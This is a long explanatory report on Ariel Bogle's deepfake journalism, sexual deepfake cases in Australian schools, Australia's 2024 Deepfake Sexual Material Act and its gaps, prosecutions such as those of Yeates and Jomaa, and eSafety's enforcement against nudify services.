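# Ariel Bogle's coverage of deepfakes and Australia's deepfake sexual material law

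## Bogle's reporting on deepfakes and the cases in Australian schools

Ariel Bogle is an Australian journalist who writes about technology, law and the internet. She was a technology reporter at the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, where she focused on surveillance, online culture and disinformation, according to the World Science Festival's biography *Ariel Bogle*. Hardie Grant, her publisher, says on its author page *Ariel Bogle* that she is now an investigations reporter at Guardian Australia and has won a Walkley Award, a leading Australian journalism prize. She has covered deepfakes since 2018 and has recently also reported on people who earn money from AI-made political posts on Facebook.

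A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities stitched in (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*). A nudify service is an app or website that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Sharing such an image without consent, or threatening to, is image-based abuse, a term that covers both real and fake intimate images.

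Australians can report such abuse to the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), the country's online safety regulator. eSafety can order the removal of an image, and said in June 2025 that it succeeded in up to 98% of these cases. It cannot bring criminal charges, which are a matter for police. Federal parliament widened the criminal law in 2024 with the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act (the 2024 Act), which covers images of adults. Sexual images of children, including fake ones, fall under separate offences for child abuse material.

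### The 2018 article

Bogle described deepfakes, then a new technique, for ABC News in *'Deep fakes'* (2018), published on 4 March according to a Monash University list of media appearances. The article opens with "It always starts with porn", by which she means that pornography has tended to show early what people will do with a new technology. A few months earlier, the news outlet Vice had found Reddit users putting the actor Gal Gadot's face on a porn performer's body with free machine-learning software. Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College who specialises in digital forensics, called this "100 per cent predictable".

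Most of the article is about politics, though. Researchers had already made Barack Obama lip-sync to a soundtrack and had controlled Vladimir Putin's face on video. For the Obama fake, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) used 17 hours of footage to learn how his face moves when he speaks. Mehrtash Harandi, a scientist at the Australian research organisation Data61, pointed to blurriness as a remaining flaw in the results, and a careful viewer could also see that the lips did not quite match the words.

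Bogle expected these flaws to disappear quickly. In describing the political danger, she drew on two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who had imagined fake videos of politicians taking bribes, using racial slurs or committing adultery. Even a poor fake might have an effect if someone released it on the eve of an election, because a government's denial, however credible, might not restore the public's trust.

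Most of the remedies in the article involve marking authentic pictures. A camera or phone would attach a watermark or digital key to each image, and anyone could later check whether the key was intact. Harandi thought this could be useful but saw almost no progress towards a common standard. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, proposed digital signatures that vendors would assign to each purchaser, but conceded that people had already cracked the encrypted keys in some digital cameras.

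Farid was even more doubtful. Millions of existing devices would not add a mark, which raised the question of whether to treat every older photo and video as untrue by default. He also expected that people who wanted to deceive would learn to remove the mark, change the picture and put the mark back. This would be worse than having no marks, because the mark would lead viewers to trust the fake.

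These doubts are about whether authentication would work. Even if it did, it wouldn't solve the problem of sexual deepfakes, because the harm doesn't depend much on anyone being fooled. Students who share a fake nude of a classmate may know that an app made it. Umbach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kugler and Pace in which respondents judged making and posting deepfake pornography to be highly harmful even when a label identified it as fake. A working system of marks would therefore help a politician targeted just before an election much more than a 15-year-old targeted by classmates.

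### Who is vulnerable

Bogle also wrote that famous people were the most vulnerable "for now", because a convincing deepfake needed a lot of video. The researchers behind the Obama video had said that hours of training footage would be hard to get for a non-celebrity. Two scientists in the article expected that to change. Harandi suggested that engineers could adapt a network trained on Obama to another person with less new footage, and Farid pointed out that anyone with hundreds or thousands of tagged photos on Facebook was already exposed.

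They were right about the direction, and Farid's numbers now look conservative. According to eSafety's June 2025 statement, nudify apps need "just one photo" and finish in seconds. In its advisory for schools, *Deepfake damage in schools*, the regulator describes the technology as free, fast and easy to use.

One photo is enough because the software no longer has to learn each person from scratch. The Obama system learned one man's face from his speeches. Diffusion models, the image generators now in common use, train on enormous collections of pictures of all kinds of people. They can already produce a plausible body, so the target's photo only has to supply the likeness. In the undressing version, the software leaves the face and background unchanged and paints an invented body over the clothes, so the image reveals nothing about the person's real body.

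The user doesn't need any skill either. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, summarise an earlier audit of 20 nudify websites, where users only had to upload a photograph and click. Training a small add-on model to reproduce a particular person is more elaborate, but it takes as few as 20 photographs, which is still far less material than 17 hours of video.

Cui and colleagues also studied who is targeted, using threads from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post photos of people and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Over the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. Of these, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities almost three to one.

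The jump from 4.7% to 55.8% probably overstates the change over time, because some of it reflects a difference between forums. Earlier researchers had concentrated on sites such as MrDeepFakes (closed since May 2025), which allowed only celebrity targets, while 4chan has no such rule. The program that separated celebrities from everyone else was also imprecise, correctly sorting 88% of a 100-image test set. But even with a generous allowance for error, the count is about 13,000 sexual fakes of ordinary people on one board in six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fame is still what puts a person at risk.

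Cui and colleagues' method also gives some support to Farid's pessimism. They ran the pictures through a leading commercial detector of AI-made images, but it missed many of the photographs that AI had altered to undress someone, because most of such a picture is still real. They had to train a second detector for these. It found 2,363 images in addition to the commercial product's 13,539, so the first detector had missed about 15% of the total.

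### The school cases

Teenagers had access to the tools within a few years of Bogle's article. In August 2023, eSafety received its first reports of students making sexual images to bully other students, according to Information Age, an Australian technology news site. A case at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a private school north-west of Melbourne, drew national attention in June 2024.

The targets were 50 girls in years nine to 12, the last four years of school. According to AAP's *Teen arrested after girls targeted in AI photo scandal*, the principal, Andrew Neal, said someone had taken the girls' faces from social media and used AI to make "obscene photographs". The images circulated on Instagram and Snapchat, researchers wrote that week in The Conversation's *What to do if you or someone you know is targeted*. They added that celebrities, mostly women, had faced this kind of abuse for nearly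 a decade, and that it was spreading as the tools became easier to get.

Police arrested a teenage boy and released him. Huang reports in *Two students suspended after AI-generated nudes of Gladstone Park Secondary College teens* that a 17-year-old boy later received a caution, a formal warning in place of a prosecution, for allegedly circulating the images.

Bogle discussed the dangers of deepfakes with Nour Haydar that month in a Guardian podcast, *The deeply troubling world of deepfakes*. According to the programme description, someone had turned innocuous social media photos of dozens of schoolgirls in Victoria into graphic nudes the week before. The description doesn't name the school, but the date and details match the Bacchus Marsh case. Bogle's 2018 article had treated pornography as an early warning and politics as the larger worry, but the podcast, judging by its description, treated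 the sexual images as a subject in their own right.

More cases followed in 2025. Early in the year, Sydney police were investigating a senior student at a school in the city's south-west for allegedly making deepfakes of female students and fake social media profiles of some of them. Information Age reported that authorities believed the student had made the images at home during the holidays. The state's education minister, Prue Car, still promised disciplinary action at school, and left it to police to determine whether a crime had been committed.

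At Gladstone Park Secondary College, in Melbourne's north-west, police believed that up to 60 students could be affected. Wedesweiler reported in *Police investigating 'despicable' alleged deepfake porn images of female students* that the school had suspended two year 11 students. Police arrested a 16-year-old boy, interviewed him and released him while they made further inquiries, according to Huang. According to ABC News' *Police investigate sexually explicit deepfake images of students at Gladstone Park Secondary* (2025), Detective Sergeant Simon Garner told reporters that it could be difficult to establish where the images had ended up online, and asked the public to report any they knew of.

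The source pictures at Gladstone Park were formal photos of the students, so a girl who had kept her social media private, or had none, might not have been any safer. Schools routinely publish such photos, and in July 2026 eSafety advised schools to consider whether each picture needs to show a face, a name or a uniform. It added that posting fewer photos, or none, would reduce the risk without removing it, because other public sources may still have pictures of the students.

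In October 2025, several families went to Eastwood Police Station in Sydney about sexual deepfakes of girls at another high school, and police opened an investigation, according to *Incident 1234* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. By April 2026, the debate had shifted to how schools respond. Costelloe (2026), in *AI deepfakes are circulating in our schools*, reported that parents had criticised a Tasmanian school for how it handled an incident with 21 female targets.

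Across these cases the reports record arrests, suspensions and one caution, and no conviction. Most of them date from the first days of an investigation, so charges may have come later. It's also possible that police never hear of many incidents. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, wrote to education ministers in June 2025 asking them to make sure that schools met their reporting duties, and said it was clear that schools were not always passing allegations of crime to police. (eSafety has since taken action against companies that supply nudify services.)

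### How common it is

In June 2025 eSafety announced that it had received more than twice as many reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images in 18 months as in the previous seven years combined. Journalists have quoted this figure more than any other, but some coverage left out the seven-year comparison, making the figure easy to misread. Cyber Daily's *eSafety Commissioner warns schools and carers of rising impact of deepfakes* (2025), for example, mentioned only a doubling over 18 months.

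If the 18-month count was more than twice the seven-year total, the average monthly rate rose more than ninefold. If the wording instead means that the running total doubled, the monthly rate rose at least 4.7 times. Both increases are much steeper than an ordinary doubling, but the number of reports could still be small if it rose from only a handful. eSafety would not disclose how many it had received, according to SBS News' *'A crisis'*. Four out of five reports involved female targets. The ABC, in a summary that the AI Incident Database reproduces, also cited eSafety's figure of at least one incident a week in Australian schools.

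eSafety's July 2026 advisory has newer numbers. Reports from under-18s about altered intimate images doubled in 2025, this time apparently in the plain year-on-year sense. And between January and March 2026 it received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff.

Much of the material in those 100 reports consisted of AI-made dance videos, face swaps, memes and invented stories about teachers and principals, and many of the reports were made under eSafety's scheme for adult cyber abuse. They therefore shouldn't be included in a count of sexual deepfakes. Almost all of them involved images from schools' own websites or social media accounts, so they are better evidence of where the pictures come from.

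Complaint counts can rise simply because people become more willing to complain. The Bacchus Marsh case and the 2024 Act both fell within eSafety's 18-month period, and the publicity probably prompted some reports that nobody would have made two years earlier. The number of reports can also differ from the number of victims, because one incident at one school can involve 50 girls and lead to 50 reports or none.

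The undercount is probably the bigger problem. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, asked adults in ten countries about abuse involving intimate images, real or fake. Among those who had experienced it, 30.9% had told no one and only 38.8% had made a report. The second figure includes reports to the platform that carried the image, so the share reported to a regulator would be smaller still. Inman Grant has also said that eSafety suspects its reports are "not the whole picture".

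A survey avoids this problem by asking people directly. The 2024 paper by Umbach and colleagues draws on the same fieldwork. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in May and June 2023, with at least 1,600 in each country. In Australia, 3.7% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, meaning that someone had made it of them, shared it or threatened to share it. This was the highest rate of the ten countries, compared with 2.2% overall. Among all respondents, 22.6% reported some form of abuse involving intimate images. The Australian figure is based on roughly 60 people, so the exact rate and Australia's top ranking are somewhat uncertain.

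It also leaves out almost everything that happened in the schools. The survey covered adults and asked about experiences since the age of 18. Respondents who reported an altered image were asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. The survey would therefore not count the still pictures that nudify apps produce as deepfakes. The fieldwork ended about two months before eSafety received its first reports of students making such images.

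The true rate among adults could also be higher, because people can only report deepfakes they know about. Umbach and colleagues note that someone who makes a deepfake for private gratification, or trades it in a closed group on Discord or Reddit, has no reason to tell the person in it. They expected rates to rise as the tools became easier to use.

One result in the survey seems to contradict eSafety's figures. Men were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%), whereas four in five of eSafety's reports from children involved female targets. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmail may explain part of the male figure, since men report more sexual extortion and a blackmailer may never post the video. They also point out that the actors and musicians who appear in most online deepfakes are unlikely to answer surveys. The survey figures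 cover adults and deepfake videos, while eSafety's cover children and any altered intimate image. Women in the survey also reported more harm from image-based abuse than men did, which may make them more likely to complain about it.

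## The 2024 Act: what it punishes and whether that is enough

### The law before 2024

Before September 2024, no federal offence in Australia mentioned deepfakes. Prosecutors could charge someone over a sexual fake under section 474.17 of the Criminal Code, a general offence of using a carriage service (a phone or internet service) to menace, harass or cause offence. An aggravated version carried a heavier penalty if the harassment involved "private sexual material". The Australian Federal Police's *Adelaide resident accused of international 'sextortion' offences* describes a charge of this kind against a 25-year-old man accused of threatening to share intimate videos and images of a former partner.

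The word "private" made the old offence hard to apply to fakes. Material was private only if the circumstances would lead a reasonable person to expect privacy. The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions (CDPP), which runs federal prosecutions, explained the problem to a Senate inquiry into the bill that became the 2024 Act, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, a chapter of the inquiry's report. If someone put a woman's face onto a publicly available pornographic video, the result generally wouldn't be private sexual material, because she couldn't expect privacy for her face and the video was already public. If the offender had instead started from a real intimate picture that she had shared in confidence, the old offence would probably have applied. On this reasoning, most pictures from nudify services would have fallen outside the offence, because they start from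 ordinary photos.

Police complained that they had to piece together charges from offences written for other purposes, but such charges could still lead to long sentences. According to AAP's *Man jailed for sharing women's images on porn site*, the Sydney bartender Andrew Hayler got nine years in prison after pleading guilty to 28 counts under the general harassment offence. Hayler had posted photos of friends, colleagues and housemates on a pornography site and put some of their faces onto explicit images. SBS News' *Man jailed for sharing digitally altered photos of women he knew* reports that the charges involved 26 women and covered about two years. The case shows that sexual deepfakes weren't simply legal before 2024, but because Hayler also wrote about wanting to assault the women, we can't tell from it whether the old law would have covered a fake posted without comment.

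The government promised a new offence after federal and state leaders met in May 2024 to discuss gender-based violence. Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus introduced the bill on 5 June, before the first reports from Bacchus Marsh Grammar, so it was not a response to that case. Parliament passed it on 21 August, and it came into force on 3 September.

Dreyfus told parliament that sharing such material was "degrading, humiliating and dehumanising for victims" and overwhelmingly targeted women and girls (Gotsis, 2025, *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW*). The government argued that the offence should depend on consent because the old privacy test didn't work for fakes. It also expected the penalties to deter people. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, agreed about deterrence. She also supported the bill because, she told the inquiry, many US technology companies "will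 not act unless it is strictly illegal", and a clear crime would help to justify making AI companies design their products to prevent this kind of misuse.

### What the Act covers

The main offence is the new section 474.17A. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, it has four elements:

- The accused used a carriage service to transmit material of another person. Transmitting includes publishing, distributing, advertising and making available.
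- The other person is, or appears to be, 18 or older.
- The material depicts, or appears to depict, that person in a sexual pose or activity, or shows their sexual organs or anal region, or the breasts of a woman.
- The accused knew that the person didn't consent to the transmission, or was reckless about it.

The maximum penalty is six years in prison. The offence covers real photos as well as AI-generated material, so it applies to a man who posts genuine nudes of his former girlfriend. It also covers fake audio.

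In federal criminal law, recklessness usually means being aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably taking it. Under the 2024 Act, it also includes giving no thought to whether the person depicted consents, so someone who forwards an image can't escape liability because they didn't consider consent.

The Act makes exceptions for law enforcement, court proceedings and genuine medical or scientific purposes. A much broader exception protects any transmission that a reasonable person would consider acceptable, given the content, the circumstances, the effect on the privacy of the person shown and that person's relationship with the sender, among other things. The accused has to point to some evidence that an exception applies, and the prosecution then has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it does not.

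Section 474.17AA raises the maximum to seven years if the sender also created or altered the material. The same maximum applies if courts had already made three or more civil penalty orders against the sender under the Online Safety Act, for acts such as posting intimate images without consent. This repeat-offender rule will probably matter little. Inman Grant told the inquiry that, to her knowledge, nobody had offended more than three times, and her office usually gets images removed without going to court. Several groups wanted the threshold lowered to one order. The Attorney-General's Department replied that it had copied the number from the old law and that the heavier penalty was meant for persistent abusers. The committee recommended a review after two years, which the Act reached in September 2026.

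Suppose a man receives a sexual fake of a woman he has never met and forwards it to a group chat. He faces up to six years in prison, even though he didn't make it. If he made the fake himself and then posted it, the maximum is seven. If he made it and kept it on his laptop, he has committed neither offence, because both require transmission. The Act doesn't cover a threat to post it either, although section 474.17 still applies to threats made by phone or online.

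If the person shown is a 15-year-old classmate, the laws on child abuse material apply instead of the 2024 Act. Gotsis, a researcher for the New South Wales (NSW) parliament, concludes that the federal and NSW versions are broad enough to include deepfakes. These laws also go further than the 2024 Act in at least one way, because accessing child abuse material is itself a crime. Most of the girls in the school cases were probably under 18, so the Act has little to do with the incidents that made sexual deepfakes a national issue, except where the target was an 18-year-old student or a teacher. Both sets of laws refer to how old the person appears to be as well as to their real age, so a fake that gives a 17-year-old an obviously adult body might fall under both.

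### Objections to the wording

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, told the inquiry that the offence could cover a wide range of innocuous conduct. For example, someone who sends a friend a clip from a commercial porn film without thinking about whether the performers agreed to its being shared seems to satisfy every element of the offence, and only the reasonable-person exception would protect them.

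The Law Council and Jonathan Clough, a law professor, wanted the prosecution to have to prove from the start that the sharing was unacceptable, as it must in Victoria. The department answered that the exception was there to prevent overly broad criminalisation. The difference may be fairly small in a trial, because the prosecution still has to disprove the exception once the accused has raised it. It matters more before a trial, because if the basic offence includes a lot of harmless behaviour, police and prosecutors have to decide which of it to pursue. The Law Council didn't think criminal liability should depend on their discretion.

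Clough also noticed that the absence of consent doesn't seem to be an element of the offence. The prosecution only has to prove that the accused knew the person in the image didn't consent, or was reckless about whether they did. On this reading, a reckless sender could be guilty even if the person had no objection, though it's hard to see why anyone would prosecute such a case. Sexual assault services feared instead that defence lawyers would exploit the Act's lack of a definition of consent. The department said that consent has its ordinary meaning, a free and voluntary agreement, and that it didn't want to create a special definition while the Law Reform Commission was examining the subject.

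The penalties were also disputed. State offences for sharing intimate images had maximums of around three years, according to the Law Council, so the same act can carry twice the maximum penalty if police choose the federal charge. The Law Council also considered recklessness too low a standard for a crime with a maximum of six or seven years. This objection seems strongest for people who forward an image thoughtlessly, and weak for people who make one, since they are unlikely to do so by accident. The Australian Human Rights Commission said the maximums fairly reflected the harm, and the committee agreed.

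Federal criminal responsibility begins at 10, so the offence can apply to a child who shares a sexual deepfake of a teacher. For children under 14, the prosecution must prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong in a criminal sense. The Law Council wanted prosecutions of anyone under 16 to require the CDPP's consent, and it recommended letting police issue cautions instead. Victoria and NSW already had similar consent rules. The Australian Federal Police replied that it had never charged anyone under 18 with the existing offence and that it looked at each case individually.

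Parliament left the consent rule out. Rebecca Delfino, an academic who studies deepfakes, had suggested making the offender's age a factor in the reasonable-person exception, but the only age on the final list of factors is that of the person depicted. A court could still consider the sender's age under "any other relevant matters". The police record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a time when few teenagers had these tools, and a policy of restraint is easier to change than a statute.

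Whether the Act deters anyone depends partly on perpetrators' motives. Asher Flynn, a criminologist at Monash University, told the inquiry that these vary a lot. Some want to humiliate a former partner, stop someone from leaving a relationship or obtain sex in return for not sharing an image. Others think they are "just having a bit of a laugh". A prison term might discourage this last group if they knew about it, which is one reason so many witnesses also asked for public education. A prison term seems less likely to stop someone already using threats to control a partner.

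### Whether making a fake should be a crime

Many witnesses complained that the bill left out people who make a sexual deepfake and never share it. Rachael Burgin, who heads a sexual assault research organisation, argued that "harm is enacted at the point of creation". The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak called the practice the "new voyeurism". Many countries have voyeurism laws that punish a man who secretly films a woman undressing, even if she never finds out and he never intends to show anyone.

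The comparison isn't exact, because a hidden camera reveals the woman's real body and a deepfake doesn't. But voyeurism laws protect people from being used sexually without their consent, as well as keeping their bodies private, and a deepfake uses a woman this way even if the body isn't hers.

There is also a more practical argument for making creation an offence. A maker who keeps an image private can share it at any time, and police who find it on a phone may be unable to prove that the phone's owner posted a copy online. A creation offence would let them act on what they have found. It wouldn't help them find it, however, and most people who make fakes for private use will presumably never come to their attention.

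The department replied mainly on constitutional grounds. Australia's federal parliament can make laws only on certain subjects. These include communications, which is why the Act is built around carriage services, but not crime in general. The department said that the states and territories usually handle offences that cover only the creation of material, including child abuse material.

Witnesses proposed several ways around this. Michael Bradley, a lawyer, argued that making AI content would need a carriage service anyway, and pointed out that federal terrorism laws already punish steps taken well before anything is distributed. Clough suggested an offence of accessing the material, or using the federal parliament's power to carry out international obligations. Bradley's argument about carriage services works well for a nudify website, where the photo and the fake both travel over the internet,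 but less well for image software run on a home computer. A federal offence could therefore probably cover most of today's users, and those it missed would tend to be more technically skilled.

The committee accepted that creating deepfake sexual material causes serious harm. It recommended that the Attorney-General keep working with the states and territories on matching offences, and that the Senate pass the bill urgently in the meantime.

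In April 2025 the Herald Sun reported that a 23-year-old man in Canberra had made more than 100 sexual deepfakes of at least 16 women, all public servants. Reportedly, he could not be charged. The text of the Act suggests that it would not cover him if he had only made the images. It also would not cover him if he had shared them only before 3 September 2024, because it applies only to transmissions from that date on, regardless of when the images were made. Either way, the women had a strong complaint that the new federal offence did not address.

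The outcome might have been different in Melbourne, because Victoria introduced offences in 2022 that cover producing an intimate image of an adult as well as distributing it or threatening to. Gotsis found that their wording includes deepfakes. NSW had no equivalent at the time. Its 2017 offences referred to "recording" an intimate image, and Gotsis doubted that this covered making a deepfake. It was also unclear whether the NSW offences applied to someone who used a deepfake to blackmail a person face to face, or who showed it to a friend on their own phone. The federal Act doesn't apply in those situations because neither involves a carriage service.

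NSW has since introduced a new offence. *The Offence of Producing or Distributing Deepfake Porn Without Consent in NSW*, a guide by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers, describes it alongside the gaps Gotsis had identified. Editing a photo to create an intimate image while reckless about the person's consent now carries up to three years in prison in NSW. South Australia added deepfake laws in late 2025. Queensland police told the Senate inquiry that their state's offence covers sharing an image in a way that would cause distress. The Human Rights Commission called the state laws "a patchwork of protections" in 2024. There are fewer gaps now, but whether it is legal to make a sexual fake of an adult can still depend on where the maker lives.

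### Prosecutions

The best-documented case under the Act is William Yeates, an Adelaide law student who was 18 when he committed the offences. Yeates took photos from a young woman's social media account, turned them into degrading sexual images and videos, and posted them on X and a site called Ero Me. Hannant dates the two counts of creating or altering sexual material to 28 October 2024 and 8 February 2025 in *Private school graduate admits deepfake offence*. The first was less than eight weeks after the Act came into force. Yeates originally faced 24 charges, but prosecutors withdrew most of them when he pleaded guilty in April 2026.

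The victim, 19 by the time of the hearing, told the court she had first seen her graduation photo on a pornographic website. The images were fake, she said, but "the impact they had is painfully real". According to The Queenslander's *‘I will heal’: deepfake porn survivor’s courageous vow* (2026), the prosecutor asked for "some actual custody", mainly to deter others.

Judge Anne Barnett sentenced Yeates on 27 October 2026 to two years and three months in prison but suspended the whole term, on condition of a three-year good behaviour bond. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that she considered the offending particularly serious because the images could reach a huge audience and remain online indefinitely. She weighed this against his youth, guilty plea, remorse, mental health diagnoses and lack of earlier offences. She also ordered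 him to pay the victim's medical expenses.

Yeates may not have been the first person prosecuted under the 2024 law, although news reports say so. Lang reports in *First look at creep who scraped photos to sextort women* that Benjamin Jomaa, a 32-year-old sales assistant from the NSW Central Coast, pleaded guilty to 17 offences. Eight were counts of using a carriage service to send sexual material knowing that the recipient did not consent, which closely resembles the offence in section 474.17A. If that was the charge, Jomaa pleaded guilty under the law before Yeates did. Yeates could still be the first person convicted of the aggravated offence for people who make the material themselves.

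Jomaa had edited photos of eight women so that they appeared topless, then sent the fakes to the women and threatened to publish the images unless he received real nudes. The targets included two sisters and a mother and daughter. If the charges were under the 2024 Act, the case shows that the Act can apply even when an offender sends a fake only to the person in it. That would make it useful against blackmailers, because the Act has no offence for threats.

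A magistrate jailed Jomaa for 27 months in April 2026. On appeal, Judge David Wilson replaced this with an order of the same length served in the community, ruling that treatment outside prison would better address his mental health conditions. The order bans him from using generative AI to alter images. Nicholas describes in *'Abhorrent' AI sextortionist wins bid to leave prison* how awkward it was to work out what this meant in practice, because nobody in court seemed to know much about AI. The prosecutors suggested leaving his access to Google Gemini unrestricted, although it can generate images.

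Offenders sentenced under older laws have spent more time in prison than Yeates and Jomaa, but that probably has more to do with the offenders than with the statutes. In September 2026 a Queensland judge sentenced Antonio Rotondo to two years for 17 offences involving fakes of women and girls, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026). He had already served that time while awaiting the outcome. Police had arrested him in October 2023, before the 2024 Act existed. Rotondo was convicted of 11 counts of stalking, had pleaded not guilty and showed no remorse, and Hayler had targeted 26 women.

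Yeates and Jomaa both sent their images to someone, so neither case tested the gap in the law on creating images without sharing them. When police arrested Jomaa in May 2025, they found the original and edited photos in a hidden folder on his phone. If he had never sent them, NSW prosecutors might well have had nothing to charge him with.

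## eSafety's enforcement and the case for acting against the tools

Julie Inman Grant supported the 2024 Act but didn't expect prosecution to be the main remedy. "We will not arrest our way out of these challenges", she told the Senate inquiry, adding that many victims who come to eSafety just want the images taken down. In her opening statement, eSafety's *Addressing deepfake image-based abuse*, she argued for putting the burden on AI companies "to engineer out potential misuse".

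Nudify services were her clearest example. She quoted one app's description, inviting users to "nudify any girl", and said it was hard to think of an innocent use for it. She also cited an investigation by Bellingcat, a group that does research with online sources, which traced many of these apps to a network under one holding company. The network hid the apps' purpose, which helped them evade enforcement.

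She also had a technical reason for acting early. Platforms and investigators recognise known child abuse images by their hash, a digital fingerprint that they compare with a shared list. A newly generated image isn't on the list until someone has reported it, and people can make such images faster than anyone can report and analyse them. Her argument is about child abuse material, but the same problem applies to new sexual fakes of adults.

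### From complaint to penalty

eSafety's powers against individuals come from the Online Safety Act. Section 75 prohibits posting an intimate image of someone without consent, or threatening to, if either the poster or the person shown ordinarily lives in Australia. It covers images that only appear to show the person, so it covers deepfakes. Unlike the 2024 Act it applies to threats, but it has the same gap for people who make an image and keep it.

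Justice Longbottom set out most of the procedure in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025):

1. The person in the image, or someone acting with their authority, complains to eSafety. They don't have to know who posted it.
2. eSafety often starts by asking the platform informally to remove the image. According to eSafety's *Log 204 Document Set* (2026), this generally works faster than a formal order.
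3. eSafety can issue a removal notice once it is satisfied that the person didn't consent. An individual who posted the image normally has 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to get it removed. Platforms have 24 hours as well, down from 48 under the previous scheme, as eSafety's *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse* explains.
4. eSafety can also give the poster a remedial direction, for example to delete every copy and post nothing further of that person.
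5. If the poster ignores these orders, eSafety can issue an infringement notice, which is a fixed fine, or ask the Federal Court for a civil penalty. It has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, and each day of ignoring a removal notice counts as a separate breach.

Any penalty goes to the Commonwealth and not to the person in the image.

Most complaints never reach court. eSafety has cited a removal rate of "up to" 98%, which is a best case. *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*, published by eSafety in September 2025, gives a rate of over 85% for image-based abuse material in the previous financial year. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what a victim can expect.

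### The Rotondo case

Antonio Rotondo, whom a Queensland judge later sentenced for stalking and other offences, was the first person to face a civil penalty under the Online Safety Act. He posted 12 sexual deepfakes of six Australians on the website MrDeepFakes between November 2022 and May 2023. He made them by running photos he found online through a nudify webpage.

On 5 May 2023, when six of the images were online, eSafety emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction concerning two of the people. He replied the same evening that he didn't live in Australia, that the notice "means nothing to me", and that eSafety should get an arrest warrant if it thought it was right. He then posted six more images in three weeks, some of them in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. Two infringement notices of about A$3,300 each had no effect either.

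eSafety went to court on 19 October 2023. By then Rotondo had come to Australia on holiday, and Queensland police arrested him on 27 October over other matters. A week later, in custody, he gave eSafety his login details, which allowed its investigators to take the images down. The first two had been online for almost a year. One of the people shown had written in her complaint that she felt violated "even though it is clearly a fake video".

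eSafety asked for a penalty of between $400,000 and $450,000. On 26 September 2025 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Rotondo to pay $343,500 plus costs. The judge set $15,000 for each of the first five images and $18,500 for the sixth, but $35,000 for each image he posted after the notice, because he had posted those in deliberate defiance of the law. Ignoring the notice and the direction cost him another $20,000 each. The judge rejected eSafety's suggestion that the penalty should be higher because the case was the first of its kind.

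Clare McGlynn, who gave expert evidence for eSafety, thinks the result matters beyond Rotondo's case. McGlynn (2025), in *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, wrote that regulators can challenge "the seeming inevitability of this abuse". Rotondo, however, had told police that "from a practical point of view you cannot stop deepfakes".

The case only partly supports McGlynn's argument. Nearly 29 months passed between the notice and the penalty, and Rotondo told the court he had no money to pay. eSafety submitted, and the judge accepted, that the images would probably never have come down without his cooperation. He cooperated only once he was in custody, and he was in custody because he had chosen to holiday in Australia just after telling eSafety to get a warrant. Someone who stayed abroad would have had much less to fear. The penalty may still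 deter people who live in Australia and have something to lose.

### How the rules bind suppliers

Section 75 applies to the person who posts an image, so it didn't cover whoever ran the webpage Rotondo used. For suppliers, eSafety relies on mandatory industry codes, which the industry drafts, and mandatory industry standards, which eSafety writes.

The first group of codes and standards deals with illegal material, mainly child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content. eSafety's two standards in this group came into force on 22 December 2024, according to its *New world-first standards set new rules*. They extend to consumer AI apps, including some nudify apps, and to the online libraries that distribute AI models. A service must take meaningful steps to prevent people from using it to make sexual images of children.

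The second group, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, is meant to keep under-18s away from pornography and other harmful but mostly legal content. eSafety (2025) lists app stores, social media and generative AI services among the businesses covered. The codes started in stages from December 2025, and the part eSafety has used against nudify services began in March 2026. An AI service that can produce sexually explicit material must use age assurance, meaning a check that a user is an adult.

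A first breach usually leads to a formal warning or a direction to comply. If the company still does nothing, eSafety can seek a civil penalty of up to $49.5 million and order search engines to stop listing the service.

Neither group of rules seems to prohibit an adult from making a fake nude of another adult. A nudify service that blocked images of children and checked its users' ages could apparently comply with both and still sell men fake nudes of women. This is a serious limitation, because Inman Grant defended the policy partly by arguing that such services have no legitimate purpose.

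### The actions so far

In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a UK company that ran some of the world's most visited nudify sites. Australians were visiting them about 100,000 times a month, and eSafety had found students using them against classmates. The company advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option, which made it hard to argue that it hadn't foreseen the misuse. eSafety didn't name the company, to avoid giving it publicity.

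The company withdrew its services from Australia in November. eSafety referred to three services then, but had mentioned two in September. Inman Grant predicted "a tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who become victims.

In the same announcement, eSafety said it had got Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models for anyone to download, to change its terms. Australians had used models from such platforms to make sexual images of real children, including survivors of abuse. The new terms require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to prevent its use for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can act against the company if it doesn't.

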